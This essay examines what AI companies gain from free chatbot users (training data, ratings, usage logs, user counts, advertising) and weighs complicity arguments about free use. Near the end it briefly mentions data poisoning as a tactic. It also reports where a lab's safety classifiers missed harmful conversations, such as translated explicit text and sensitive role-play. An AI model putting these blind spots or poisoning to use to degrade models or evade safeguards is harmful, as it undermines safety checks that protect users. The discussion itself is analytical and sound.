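# What AI companies gain from users besides payment: data, feedback and user numbers

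## What a user gives an AI company besides money

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They compete to build more capable models before their rivals do, which people who follow the field call the race.

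Frontier labs sell subscriptions, but they also offer free tiers, usually with limits on use and sometimes with advertising. The company still gains from people who don't pay. It may train on their conversations, learn from their ratings, record how their sessions went, count them in its published user numbers, and sell advertising space. People who worry about the AI race therefore ask whether using a chatbot for free helps make the next model stronger, and whether a privacy setting changes that.

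### Who pays, and on what terms

Most users of ChatGPT pay nothing. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from its September developer conference, puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. In early December, OpenAI told reporters that it had more than 100 million paying subscribers across personal and business plans, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). So roughly one user in twelve pays, and about 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT for free.

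The fraction is approximate because a subscriber who does not open ChatGPT in a given week is counted in the 100 million but not in the 1.2 billion, and because one person can hold both a business seat and a free personal account. These discrepancies are far too small to change the finding that most users don't pay. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, a February 2026 announcement, listed more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, or about one paying user in fifteen. The paying share has risen since then, but the number of people who pay nothing has also grown, by roughly 260 million.

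The type of account affects what a company may do with a conversation more than the price does. Consumer plans are for individuals. OpenAI's include a free tier and an $8 subscription with advertising (Muppidi, *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*). Plus costs $20 a month and Pro costs $100 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Business plans cover an organisation's staff. Developers use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive the reply, normally for a fee that rises with the amount of text.

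OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts, depending on the user's settings, but by default it does not train on content from business workspaces or the API. Free and paid personal accounts are treated the same way, so a person who pays $100 a month for Pro gets more use of the product, but the payment does not by itself keep their conversations out of training.

### One free conversation, step by step

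Suppose a tenant in Glasgow photographs a letter about a rent increase, uploads it to the free version of ChatGPT and asks whether the increase is legal. The first answer describes English law. The tenant replies that the flat is in Scotland, gets a better answer and clicks the thumbs-up.

OpenAI stores the exchange so that the tenant can find it again in the chat history. If the tenant deletes it, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, except for what it needs for legal or security reasons. It can also keep a chat that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. The tenant may therefore delete the chat too late to remove its text from a training set.

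If the tenant has left the training setting on, OpenAI may then select the questions, the model's replies and the photographed letter for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company first takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, which here would presumably include the names and the address on the letter. Authorised staff may read the conversation to improve the model. Contractors may receive portions of it to label, for instance with a note that the first answer applied the wrong law. OpenAI says only that it "may use" conversations and gives no figure for the share it picks. With more than a billion users a week, it can be selective, so the tenant's exchange will quite possibly never be used for training.

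If OpenAI does pick it, the exchange joins a training process with two broad stages, which Anthropic describes for its own model, Claude. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. It picks up grammar and basic facts, but it is still a text-completer and not yet much of an assistant. Post-training makes it more useful as an assistant. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, human reviewers judge them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the better kinds of answer more likely. The developer also trains the model on examples of good answers, which is called fine-tuning.

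A single chat about rent adds very little to the text used in pre-training. It is more useful in post-training, because it shows what a real person wanted and where the model went wrong. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users, along with human trainers and researchers, among the sources of training information, but doesn't tie them to one stage. The useful parts are probably the tenant's question and correction, since the model wrote the answers. A lab could put the question to a newer model and grade the reply, or keep it as a test for models that confuse Scottish and English law. It could also have a model write a thousand similar questions. OpenAI reports growing use of synthetic data, which is training material generated by models, and a lab that can produce such material cheaply has less need of any one real conversation.

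Then there is the thumbs-up. It is explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement by the user. Labs commonly turn judgements of this sort into a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, because asking a human about every draft would take far too long. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard set-up, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

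P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A one-point gap raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. This method suits choices between two answers shown side by side. A lab has to do more work to get a preference from a lone thumbs-up, which judges one answer without comparing it to another.

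The tenant also gave implicit feedback, a judgement that a company can infer from behaviour, without meaning to. The message about Scotland suggests that the previous answer fell short, because people rarely correct an answer that has helped them. Programmers send a similar signal when they accept or delete a line of code that the model suggests. Implicit feedback is plentiful because it takes no extra effort from the user, but it is ambiguous, since someone who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up.

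Besides the words of the session, the company can log that someone uploaded one photograph, sent two messages and left after six minutes. Usage statistics like these help a product team see which features people use and how much computing capacity the product needs on a weekday evening. The tenant also adds one to the product's weekly active users, the number of people who used it at least once in seven days. Each person counts once, whether they ask a single question about rent or chat for fifty hours over several visits.

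Last, the free version may show the tenant an advertisement, say for a removal firm. The firm pays for the tenant's attention. OpenAI says it does not sell user data or share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers.

### The five channels

The tenant has paid the company nothing but has given it five things. These differ in what they can improve and in whether they are subject to a training opt-out, the setting people use to tell a company not to train on their conversations.

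| Channel | What it can improve | Does a training opt-out stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | The model, mostly in post-training and testing | Yes, for new conversations |
| Feedback | The model, and to some extent the product | Only in part |
| Usage statistics | The product and the planning of capacity | No |
| Headcount | The company's access to capital | No |
| Attention to advertising | The company's income | No |

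So far, the claim that conversation text improves models rests on the companies' own statements. OpenAI tells users that sharing content makes its models more accurate, more capable in general and safer. The mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI wants users to leave the sharing setting on and gives no measurements, so its statement shows at best that sharing helps, not how much.

A user who has opted out of training may still give Anthropic a conversation to train on by rating an answer. Anthropic lists conversations submitted as feedback as a source of training data, separately from conversations of users who have opted in to training. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, though it removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Users can avoid this by not rating answers. It is less clear whether the opt-out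 covers implicit feedback. A correction is part of the conversation's text, so the opt-out should cover it, but the time a person spends on an answer is log data.

Those logs are usage statistics, so an opt-out that covers the content of conversations doesn't affect them. A company has to count a free user's messages anyway to enforce the limits of the free tier. OpenAI leaves the content of businesses and developers out of training by default, but they can choose to share it. OpenAI says it uses what they share to identify usage patterns and measure quality, as well as to inform training.

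OpenAI's Dots are decent evidence that watching people use a product helps a company fix it. Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that act on the user's behalf, for example by sending emails or making purchases. Forlini reported that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for Pro subscribers only, worked with those subscribers to make Dots more reliable, and opened them to Plus subscribers in December. The case is weaker evidence about free users, because the testers were paying $100 a month and OpenAI valued them as eager early adopters. OpenAI also credited the wider release to research that had made its models cheaper to run, and that research has no obvious connection to users' chats.

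OpenAI wrote more broadly in February that its product improves as usage grows, with faster responses, higher reliability, stronger safety and more consistent performance. Most of these are improvements to the service, and a chatbot could become faster and more dependable without its model becoming any more capable. AI companies are competing to build more capable models. Still, a better service keeps users and attracts new ones.

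If user numbers matter, it is because investors and partners look at them. OpenAI gave the figure of 900 million weekly users in the same announcement in which it disclosed $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. In another 2026 announcement, it advertised itself by claiming six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and four times the total time spent. Journalists also track these numbers. When OpenAI passed one billion active users in July, CTV News noted that the company had reportedly expected to get there earlier in the year and had run into stronger competition. These examples show which numbers OpenAI wants people to see, but not that any investor paid more because of them, let alone because of the users who pay nothing.

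Advertising, like user numbers, affects the model only through the money it brings in. Income and investment pay for compute, the chips and data centres that a lab uses to train its models and serve its users. The February deals included capacity for both. A free user could therefore help to pay for training a stronger model, but also takes up capacity that the lab might have used elsewhere, and the net effect depends on the amounts involved. Subscribers to the $8 plan also see advertising, so seeing it doesn't mean that a user is on a free plan. Whether a person sees advertising depends on the plan and the company, not on the training setting.

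A tenant who had turned off training before uploading the letter, and had not clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, would have withheld the text from training and given no rating. The company would still have logged the session, counted the user and perhaps shown the advertisement. Whether the tenant would have withheld most of what matters or very little depends on how much each channel helps a company build stronger models, and on which channels a user can really switch off.

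## Two opposing views: any use is support, or free use gives nothing that matters

People who worry about the AI race disagree about whether non-paying users help drive it. Critics of free use say that anyone who uses ChatGPT supports OpenAI, even without paying. Defenders reply that one more free user gives the company nothing that matters, and may even leave it slightly worse off.

### Why critics object even to free use

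Debate about the ethics of chatbots tends to centre on subscriptions. Some people who fear where AI is heading pay for ChatGPT anyway, and some have proposed offsetting the subscription by donating the same amount to organisations that work on AI risk. Critics of free use find this focus on payment odd. They point out that someone who pays nothing still supplies real-world data that researchers can use to train more capable models, and gives investors a reason to fund that research. They are surprised that so few people who share their fears object to free use.

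Others advise against the free tier in particular because of what a company can extract from the conversations. They suspect that it trains on personal information and also sells it, though OpenAI denies selling it. Training depends on a privacy setting, so that complaint applies equally to paid personal accounts.

In 2026 the historian Rutger Bregman urged people to join the QuitGPT boycott, arguing that OpenAI was losing money and market share and that investors were watching its subscriber numbers closely. Those numbers cover only paying users, though OpenAI includes free users in the weekly user count it publishes. His argument therefore applies to free users only if investors care about that count too.

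Critics know that one user is a tiny part of the total. Some answer that individual choices are the only leverage a consumer has, and compare giving up chatbots to going vegan. Others set consequences aside and compare using a chatbot to eating at a restaurant whose owner killed your family and got away with it. Even if it were the best restaurant in town and your dinner there would do no further harm, you would probably eat somewhere else. Defenders object that AI companies are reckless, not malicious. Critics reply that they would avoid a reckless killer's restaurant too.

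Perhaps they would. The analogy explains why a person might feel disgust at using ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that using ChatGPT supports anything, because the diner isn't helping anyone to kill. To show that it does, critics need a theory in which people can share responsibility for a harm without affecting whether it happens.

### Kutz: taking part without making a difference

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz offers such a theory in his book *Complicity*. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of one of his talks, he starts from two assumptions that most people learn early in life: a person is accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could control whether it happened. Under these assumptions, nobody is accountable when a large group does something terrible that no single member made a difference to or could have stopped.

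Kutz draws on the testimony of people who took part in the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. They felt accountable for what they had done together, regardless of how much their own part had changed the outcome. Kutz concludes that anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong that others do is accountable for it, whatever difference they make. Participating intentionally means acting with the aim of contributing to the group's shared end.

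Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, develops the point through a burglary in New Zealand. Larkin overheard people at a party planning to rob a liquor store and went to stand watch outside without telling them, but he arrived too late. Kutz changes the story so that Larkin arrives in time but never has to shout a warning. Larkin then contributes nothing to the burglary, yet Kutz argues that he is an accomplice, because his help could have mattered and he meant it to. Kutz also argues that if I urge a burglar on and he hears me, I am an accomplice even if this makes him less keen.

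Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and causality*, disagrees, arguing that a person can participate in another's wrong only by causally contributing to it. If Gardner is right, critics have to show that a free user's data or presence in the user count contributes something. On Kutz's view, they don't have to show this, but they do have to show that the user intends to take part.

That is hard to show for most people. The tenant in Glasgow who asks ChatGPT about a rent increase wants to know whether the increase is legal, and probably never thinks about OpenAI's research plans. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, raises the same difficulty about people who buy clothes from sweatshops. Hardly anyone buys a T-shirt in order to contribute to exploitation. Kutz's principle also requires a group with a common end, and shoppers and manufacturers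 don't form one. Lawford-Smith loosens the principle so that a shopper could participate in the company's end instead, but finds that it still fails because the shopper doesn't intend that either.

A few free users fit Kutz's account. Someone who carefully rates answers to help OpenAI build a better model intends to contribute to the model. So does someone who leaves the training setting on because OpenAI says that shared conversations make its models more capable. On Kutz's view, both are taking part even if OpenAI never uses what they send. But the goal they share with OpenAI may be narrower than critics need, because a person can want ChatGPT to get Scottish law right without wanting OpenAI to build something dangerous before its rivals do.

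Courts have faced a similar choice about what an accomplice must have in mind. When Kutz was writing, British courts could convict someone for an act they merely knew would tend to help another's crime, while the dominant American rule required that they act with the purpose of helping. Building AI models isn't a crime, so the comparison is limited, but a well-informed free user comes much closer to complicity under the British test than under the American one. Critics would do better with a theory based on what users know.

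### Lepora and Goodin: degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguish complicity from the many other ways of being involved in someone else's wrongdoing. Their 2017 summary, *On complicity and compromise*, defines it as a secondary, at least potentially causal contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit because each is a principal, while people whose involvement has no causal role, such as someone who pardons a wrong long past, are less than complicit.

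In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) sets out minimum conditions for being responsible for complicity. The person must act voluntarily and must believe, or have good reason to believe, that the other party is doing wrong and that their own act will contribute to it. They don't have to want the wrong to succeed. If you draw a floor plan of a bank for a man you know to be a robber, you are complicit even if you hope the police catch him.

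The phrase "potentially causal" covers cases like a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks. *Digital complicity* (2018), which applies the theory to technology, explains that each soldier is potentially essential to the death, because each knows that their own rifle may be loaded. A free user who leaves training on is in a comparable position, because OpenAI may or may not train on the conversation and the user will never find out. However, the comparison makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, since a firing squad has only a few rifles and ChatGPT has more than a billion users.

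Lepora and Goodin don't stop at yes or no. They treat blame as a matter of degree and express it in a formula, which *Digital complicity* gives as:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for an act of complicity. RF stands for the person's responsibility for the act, BF for how bad the main wrong is, CF for how much the person contributes, and SP for how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. If responsibility is zero, there is no blame, as with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. Some blame can remain even when shared purpose is zero.

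Under this formula, attitude can easily outweigh a tiny contribution, which matters for free users. Suppose two people use ChatGPT in the same way, each is fully responsible (RF = 1), and badness times contribution comes to 0.1 for both. One dreads the race and scores 0 for shared purpose, so their blame is 0.1. The other wants OpenAI to win and scores 5, so their blame is 5.1. These numbers are invented, and Lepora and Goodin fix no units.

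*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists all the factors that make up responsibility and contribution. The table applies these factors to someone who uses a chatbot for free.

| Factor | What it measures | A typical free user |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Whether the person had a real choice | High, unless an employer or school requires the chatbot |
| Knowledge of contribution | Whether they knew, or should have known, that they were helping | Patchy: anyone can find the training setting, but few people think about user counts |
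| Knowledge of wrongness | Whether they knew, or should have known, that the company was doing wrong | Varies, and people dispute whether the company is doing wrong |
| Centrality | How large and how necessary the contribution is | Close to nil |
| Proximity | How near the act is to the harm in the chain of causes | Remote: the company must still select the data, train a model and release it |
| Reversibility | Whether the person can undo it | Low for text already in a training set; high for the weekly count, which drops when the user stays away |
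| Temporality | Whether the act is a one-off or part of a pattern | Often a daily habit |
| Planning role | Whether the person helped to make the plan | None |
| Responsiveness | Whether the two sides adjust to each other | The company adapts to users in bulk, hardly ever to one of them |
| Shared purpose | How far the person wants what the company wants | Usually little, more for enthusiasts |

Lawford-Smith applies the same factors to people who buy sweatshop goods and expects them to score high on contribution. Their purchases are seldom central and never planned with the company, but shoppers repeat them often and usually can't undo them. That seems too harsh, at least for chatbot users. Contribution is supposed to be a weighted average of the six factors, but nobody has set the weights. If repetition can make up for having almost no effect, then doing something harmless every day would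 count as a large contribution to harm. Centrality surely deserves most of the weight, and a free user scores close to zero on it.

Critics can still appeal to the badness factor. In *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, Brock (2016) recounts Lepora and Goodin's example of a postman who delivers mail for the Nazis. His contribution to the Holocaust is very small, but multiplied by the badness of the Holocaust, it may still leave him with considerable responsibility. Critics of free use reason in the same way when they say that an AI catastrophe would be so terrible that even a tiny share of responsibility for it is serious. But an AI catastrophe is a risk, not something that has happened, so its badness has to be discounted by its probability. Whether the result is large or small then depends on the actual figures, which the formula doesn't provide.

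A person who has read widely about AI risk and believes that OpenAI is acting recklessly easily meets Lepora and Goodin's knowledge conditions. The tenant in Glasgow, who has never thought about it, may not meet them. Awkwardly, their theory then makes the worried user more blameworthy than the tenant for the same free conversation, unless the tenant ought to have known better.

All of this assumes that the labs are doing something wrong, because nobody can be complicit unless someone else is doing wrong. Brock deliberately picks cases where few readers would doubt the wrongdoing, such as factories that expose workers to chemicals that cause irreversible disease. Whether it is wrong to train frontier models is far more contested. Critics think the labs are gambling with other people's lives. Someone who thinks the labs are doing nothing wrong will see nothing to be complicit in, and no theory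 of complicity will change their mind.

### Is using a service the same as joining its maker's project?

Critics can also use an argument from Martin (2014) that suits free users better than anything in Kutz. In *Consumer Complicity in Factory Farming*, Martin asks how buying a factory-farmed chicken differs from splitting a restaurant bill with friends who ordered one, since both give the farmer money. Martin answers that the person who buys the chicken joins a consumer group, whose function is to signal demand. Companies scarcely notice individuals, but they plan around groups. You belong to the group if you know, or are culpably ignorant of the fact, that your purchase signals demand together with everyone else's, even if you don't intend it to.

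ChatGPT's weekly users look very much like such a group. OpenAI publishes their number, and anyone who opens the app joins the group, whether or not they pay.

It is less clear what the group signals demand for. Martin's meat-eaters signal demand for meat at prices that only crowded factory farms can offer, so their demand includes the wrongful method. Free users signal demand for a free chatbot, which a company could provide with the model it already has, without ever training a more dangerous one. On Martin's reasoning, then, using a free tier doesn't by itself settle whether someone signals support for the race. A person who switches to whichever lab has just released the strongest model signals it much more clearly than a person who is content with last year's.

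Katz doubts that buying something amounts to joining a group action. He imagines a chain store that sells a million dresses a year made by enslaved children, and would stop stocking them only if sales fell below ten thousand. One more purchase changes nothing, but Katz argues that the buyer still contributes. If a motion needs three votes and four people vote for it, no single vote is necessary, but each belongs to a set of three that is enough to pass the motion, so it is natural to call each vote a cause.

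That argument is sound but limited, as Katz acknowledges. Each buyer's contribution is very small because there are so many others. He concludes that complicity alone isn't enough to show that buying from such companies is usually wrong, all things considered.

*Against Market Complicity* rejects the whole approach, arguing that trading with people does not make us responsible for decisions we have no power to make. Free users have no say over what OpenAI trains, so this is a fair reply to anyone who would hold them accountable for OpenAI's decisions. It is a weaker reply to Lepora and Goodin, who hold accomplices accountable only for their own contribution.

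Free users may not contribute to the company at all. Katz's shopper pays money, so the purchase clearly helps the seller, but a free user pays nothing and uses computing power that the company has to pay for.

### Why defenders see no harm in free use

The simplest defence of using chatbots is that more than a billion people do, so nobody at OpenAI will notice if one of them stops. Defenders add that the tools are useful, that a general boycott is not going to happen, and that conscientious people would do more good through their work or donations than by worrying about their tiny share of a company's traffic. Some also argue that it would be bad for the world if the people most worried about AI were the only ones not using it.

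A more interesting defence says that even a paying user's money makes no difference, and free use matters even less, because the labs are not short of funds. If OpenAI needs another billion dollars, it can raise it by selling shares. Popularity may raise the share price, but that only affects who owns how much of the company. A lab valued at $500 billion that wants to raise $10 billion has to give the new investors about 2% of itself. If a surge of users lifts the valuation to $550 billion, it gives up about 1.8%. The existing owners keep a little more, but the research budget is $10 billion either way.

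This argument assumes that the lab will raise the same amount whatever its shares are worth, but companies don't generally behave like that. When investors are keen, a company can raise more for the same slice of ownership, and a lab that wants more chips has good reason to do so. If usage affected only how shares are divided, a billion people could leave ChatGPT tomorrow without slowing OpenAI's research. But a company that had just lost all its users would struggle to sell shares at any price. The conclusion may well be right for a single user, but mostly because one user is such a small part of the total, and not because the lab can raise money easily.

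Defenders who make the funding argument partly allow for this. They say they might reconsider if their own use drew other people in, if they belonged to a boycott big enough for the company to notice, or if they were spending a lot of money.

*Against Vibes Part 2*, a 2026 blog post by an academic who is hostile to the AI industry, argues that neither using a model nor paying for a subscription empowers the industry, because it relies on investment and debt. Many subscriptions seem to cost the companies more than they bring in, so a boycott might even help them. The author holds this view despite also thinking that empowering the industry causes harm, and that any action that causes harm is wrong, however small the harm.

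The post also claims that the industry would be just as powerful if every human being boycotted it. This is hard to believe because, as noted above, investors are betting on future customers. The post's exception for *uncritical* use is more convincing. People do give a company power when they accept its claims about its product without question, or help spread the product where it does harm. But that depends more on what they say and do about AI than on whether they have a free account.

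### Does leaving the free tier hurt the company or help it?

One person without a subscription responded to Bregman's appeal by asking whether quitting ChatGPT's free tier would help or hurt OpenAI more. OpenAI would save the computing power it now spends on them, but investors might lose some confidence in the company.

A free user who leaves hurts the company if their data, ratings, advertising income and place in the user count are together worth more to it than the computing power they use. Otherwise, leaving helps the company. OpenAI presumably expects to gain from having a free tier, or it wouldn't offer one. But a company can gain from its free users as a whole while losing money on many of them, just as a shop can profit from free samples even if most people who eat them buy nothing.

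Whether free use supports a company could also depend on how much a person uses the service, even among people on the same free plan. A light user adds as much to the weekly total as a heavy user and costs far less to serve, but the heavy user sees more advertising and leaves more text behind.

### How much the facts would settle

A complicity theorist can object to free use while agreeing with its defenders that one user makes no difference, that the labs have plenty of money, and that free use uses up computing power.

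Kutz's principle applies regardless of how much difference a person makes. He also describes an accomplice who hands a burglar a second set of tools in case the first set breaks. A rich lab doesn't need another user any more than a burglar with good tools needs another set, but on Kutz's view that excuses neither the user nor the accomplice. And if encouragement that backfires can still make someone an accomplice, so can support that costs the company more in computing than it brings in.

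Lepora and Goodin can grant the same facts, though less easily. Their account requires only a potential contribution, and a conversation can be useful as training data even though answering it cost the company money. To defeat their argument, defenders of free use would have to show that the company would be better off without the user in every realistic scenario, which they have not done. Lepora and Goodin judge people by what they could reasonably expect when they acted, so a user with good grounds for believing this would not be complicit.

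Even so, the theorists' case is much weaker if free use really makes no difference. Kutz's principle then applies only to people who mean to help, and Lepora and Goodin's formula assigns most of the others only slight blame, which is easy to outweigh. Brock discusses Oskar Schindler, who made armaments for the Nazi regime and used his factory to save more than 1,200 Jewish workers. He was complicit, but he did the right thing. A free user needs far less justification, and finding out whether a landlord is breaking the law may well be enough.

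So critics who want to show that free use is a serious matter, and not merely a slight taint, have to win on the facts after all. Several are in dispute:

- whether users' conversations and ratings make models noticeably more capable, and how much one more person's would add;
- whether opting out of training removes most of what a free user gives, or only the text;
- whether a typical free user costs the company more than they bring in;
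- whether investors respond to the number of free users or only to subscribers and revenue;
- whether extra money speeds up a lab's research or mostly benefits its shareholders;
- whether one person's decision to leave ever changes what a company does, by itself or by bringing other people along.

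## Two views on data: withhold it while using AI, or give it to a lab one trusts

Many users keep using a chatbot but refuse to let the company train on what they write. Others also think their conversations are valuable, but conclude that they should give them to the developer they trust most. Critics and defenders of free use mostly don't separate using a chatbot from providing data, and treat free use as a single act that either supports the company or doesn't.

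### Using the model without teaching it

Some people who worry about AI risk think they can use chatbots responsibly if they turn off training on their conversations. Some also argue that heavy users cost a lab more than they bring in. Free use with training turned off then looks almost like sabotage, since the company pays for the computing and learns nothing from the text. Even if free users are not a burden overall, the company still learns nothing from their text, provided it keeps its promise not to train on it.

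Withholding data takes a deliberate step, because AI companies often train on chats by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six developers it sampled do so, and that some offer no opt-out. People who take that step usually do it for privacy. In TidBITS's *Should You Let Claude Learn from Your Chats?*, a regular ChatGPT user describes turning training off in ChatGPT and then in Claude, reasoning that text probably can't be removed from a model after training. In Key Discussions' *Assume that "How is Claude doing this session?" is a privacy loophole*, a heavy user reports paying OpenAI $50 a month for a two-seat business account, despite not needing the second seat, because it comes with stronger privacy promises than the $20 personal plan. This user also never clicks thumbs up or down. Neither user is trying to slow the AI race, but their habits show that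 a person can rely on these tools and still give the company very little to train on.

CivAI's *You're still the product* gives people who aren't worried about privacy a reason to withhold their data. Older free services used people's data to target advertisements at them. AI companies also use it to improve models that can then do paid work, so users now contribute their intelligence as well as their attention.

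### Data as labour

Economists made a similar argument before ChatGPT existed. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argued that companies treat user data as capital that they produce by observing willing people, and so overlook users' part in creating it. They proposed treating data at least partly as labour, to give users a reason to supply it and to spread the gains more evenly. They expected resistance from dominant monopsonists, buyers with so little competition that they can set their own price, which for user data has mostly been zero. They suggested competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" to counter these buyers' power.

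Lanier and Weyl, who co-wrote the paper, add that paying for data might give people income and a sense of purpose if machines take over many traditional jobs. Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner have called for data unions, which would bargain with technology companies for their members.

A free user gets the same chatbot after switching training off, so the company isn't offering it in exchange for the user's text in particular. This counts against the reply that the company already compensates free users for their data by giving them a chatbot.

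Supporters of data as labour see opting out as a way to bargain, like refusing to work until the employer offers a wage. They object to helping improve models without pay, not to the improvement itself. Someone who fears the AI race has a different aim, and paying users for data could work against it, because paid users would probably supply more and better data.

### Data leverage

In *Data Leverage* (2021), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and three co-authors worked out what users could do with this bargaining power. They define data leverage as the power the public has over companies because their technologies depend on data people generate. A group exerts it by supplying or withholding data to harm a company's technology, by helping a competitor's technology, or by threatening to do either. They describe three ways of doing this.

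In a data strike, people withhold or delete data. They can do this without leaving the service, as when an Amazon customer keeps shopping but stops writing reviews. A chatbot user who turns training off and stops rating answers is doing much the same thing, at least if others join in and the aim is to put pressure on the company. Deleting old data is less certain to work, because a company may keep a model that has already learned from it. Regulators can require the company to delete both. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photographs and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

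Conscious data contribution means giving data to an organisation one supports, usually a competitor of the company one wants to pressure. This is easier than quitting the old service, because people can keep using it while they help the new one. Data poisoning means supplying false or harmful data to make a model trained on it perform badly.

Vincent and colleagues expect data strikes to work only when they are large, because extra data improves a model less and less as the dataset grows. A company with billions of users may not notice a small strike. For the same reason, a minority of users can help a competitor substantially by giving it their data. Drawing on earlier research, Vincent and colleagues estimate that about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best performance it could reach with everyone's data.

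A simple curve makes the asymmetry easier to see. Suppose performance equals the share of users' data that a company holds, raised to the power 0.14:

performance = share^0.14

A newcomer with 20% of the data then reaches 80% of the best possible performance. If the same people take their data away from the incumbent, the incumbent still has 80% of the data and keeps about 97% of its performance. The curve is only an illustration, since real curves differ from task to task.

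The same curve also poses a problem for anyone who wants to help a favourite AI lab, because the large gain goes to a competitor that starts with almost nothing. A rival that moves from 50% of the data to 51% improves by about a quarter of a percentage point. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have plenty of conversations already, so one more user's data probably makes little difference to either the lab that receives it or the lab that loses it.

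Vincent revisited the idea in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, written in 2026 while the QuitGPT boycott was claiming 1.5 million participants and use of Claude seemed to be surging. He doesn't endorse any lab. He advises users, even enthusiasts, to opt out of training by default, and to opt in only in return for a direct benefit or much more openness about what the company does with the data. Users who hold back now, he argues, can bargain later. He also suggests exporting chats and rotating between products to keep switching easy.

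Vincent accepts that any one person has less effect now that training sets are larger. He sees more leverage in scarce material, especially the data and judgement needed to test models in specialised fields, where a user might be one of only ten experts. A specialist's careful correction would therefore be more worth withholding, or giving, than the Glasgow tenant's question about rent.

People who withhold their text still add to a company's user count. In the forum thread *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?*, one commenter guesses that subscribers are most valuable to a company as evidence of growth and of willingness to pay. A free user who has opted out still provides evidence of growth. If investors pay more for a lab with more free users when its revenue is the same, and if the text adds little to the next model, that user still makes the more valuable contribution. The best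 reply is that withholding text has almost no downside for the user, so it's worth doing even if it removes only part of what the company gains. People who also want to stay out of the count can run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, or use a lab's model through an intermediary such as DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, although the lab may then earn a fee.

### The case for giving data to a trusted lab

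Some people who worry about AI think strengthening Anthropic may be good for the world, because they consider it the least unsafe of the leading labs. They usually make this argument about money, but it applies to data too. Someone who accepts it would let Anthropic train on their Claude chats, opt out of training in other companies' products, and rate answers with some care.

Anthropic asks for the data on similar grounds. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced the current training choice for personal accounts. In it, Anthropic told users that their data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would help future Claude models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. One switch covers both uses, so a user can't accept the first and decline the second.

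People also have a more self-interested reason to share their data. *A Harbinger of the Future of Content?* (2023), a blog post about the *New York Times* withholding its articles from AI training, points out that a model with no training data on your field is unlikely to be much use to you there. Vincent and colleagues make the same point about data strikes, which tend to hurt the strikers most. This might be a good reason to opt in for a speaker of a small language or a specialist in an obscure branch of law, but not for someone who mostly asks about recipes, because millions of others ask the same things.

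### Does user data make the safeguards better?

The best published evidence comes from Anthropic's own analysis of conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a system of the same name that uses Claude to summarise large numbers of chats and group similar ones. For safety work, staff with special permission can trace a suspicious group to the accounts behind it.

Anthropic used Clio to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a co-ordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. It also found a network using identical complex prompts to produce sexual role-play, and a group of accounts reselling access to Claude. When Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, its staff used Clio to look for kinds of misuse they hadn't predicted, and adjusted their safety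 measures accordingly.

The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for harmful conversations. They had a Claude model score a random sample of chats from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were, then compared each group's average score with how often the classifiers flagged chats in that group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). When the researchers examined the groups where the measures disagreed, they found that the classifiers raised false alarms about CVs, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

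This is good evidence that conversations help a lab find abuse and see where its safeguards fail. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards then improved, because the researchers don't report error rates before and after a fix. They also treated another Claude model's scores as correct, so some of the errors they found may have been that model's own.

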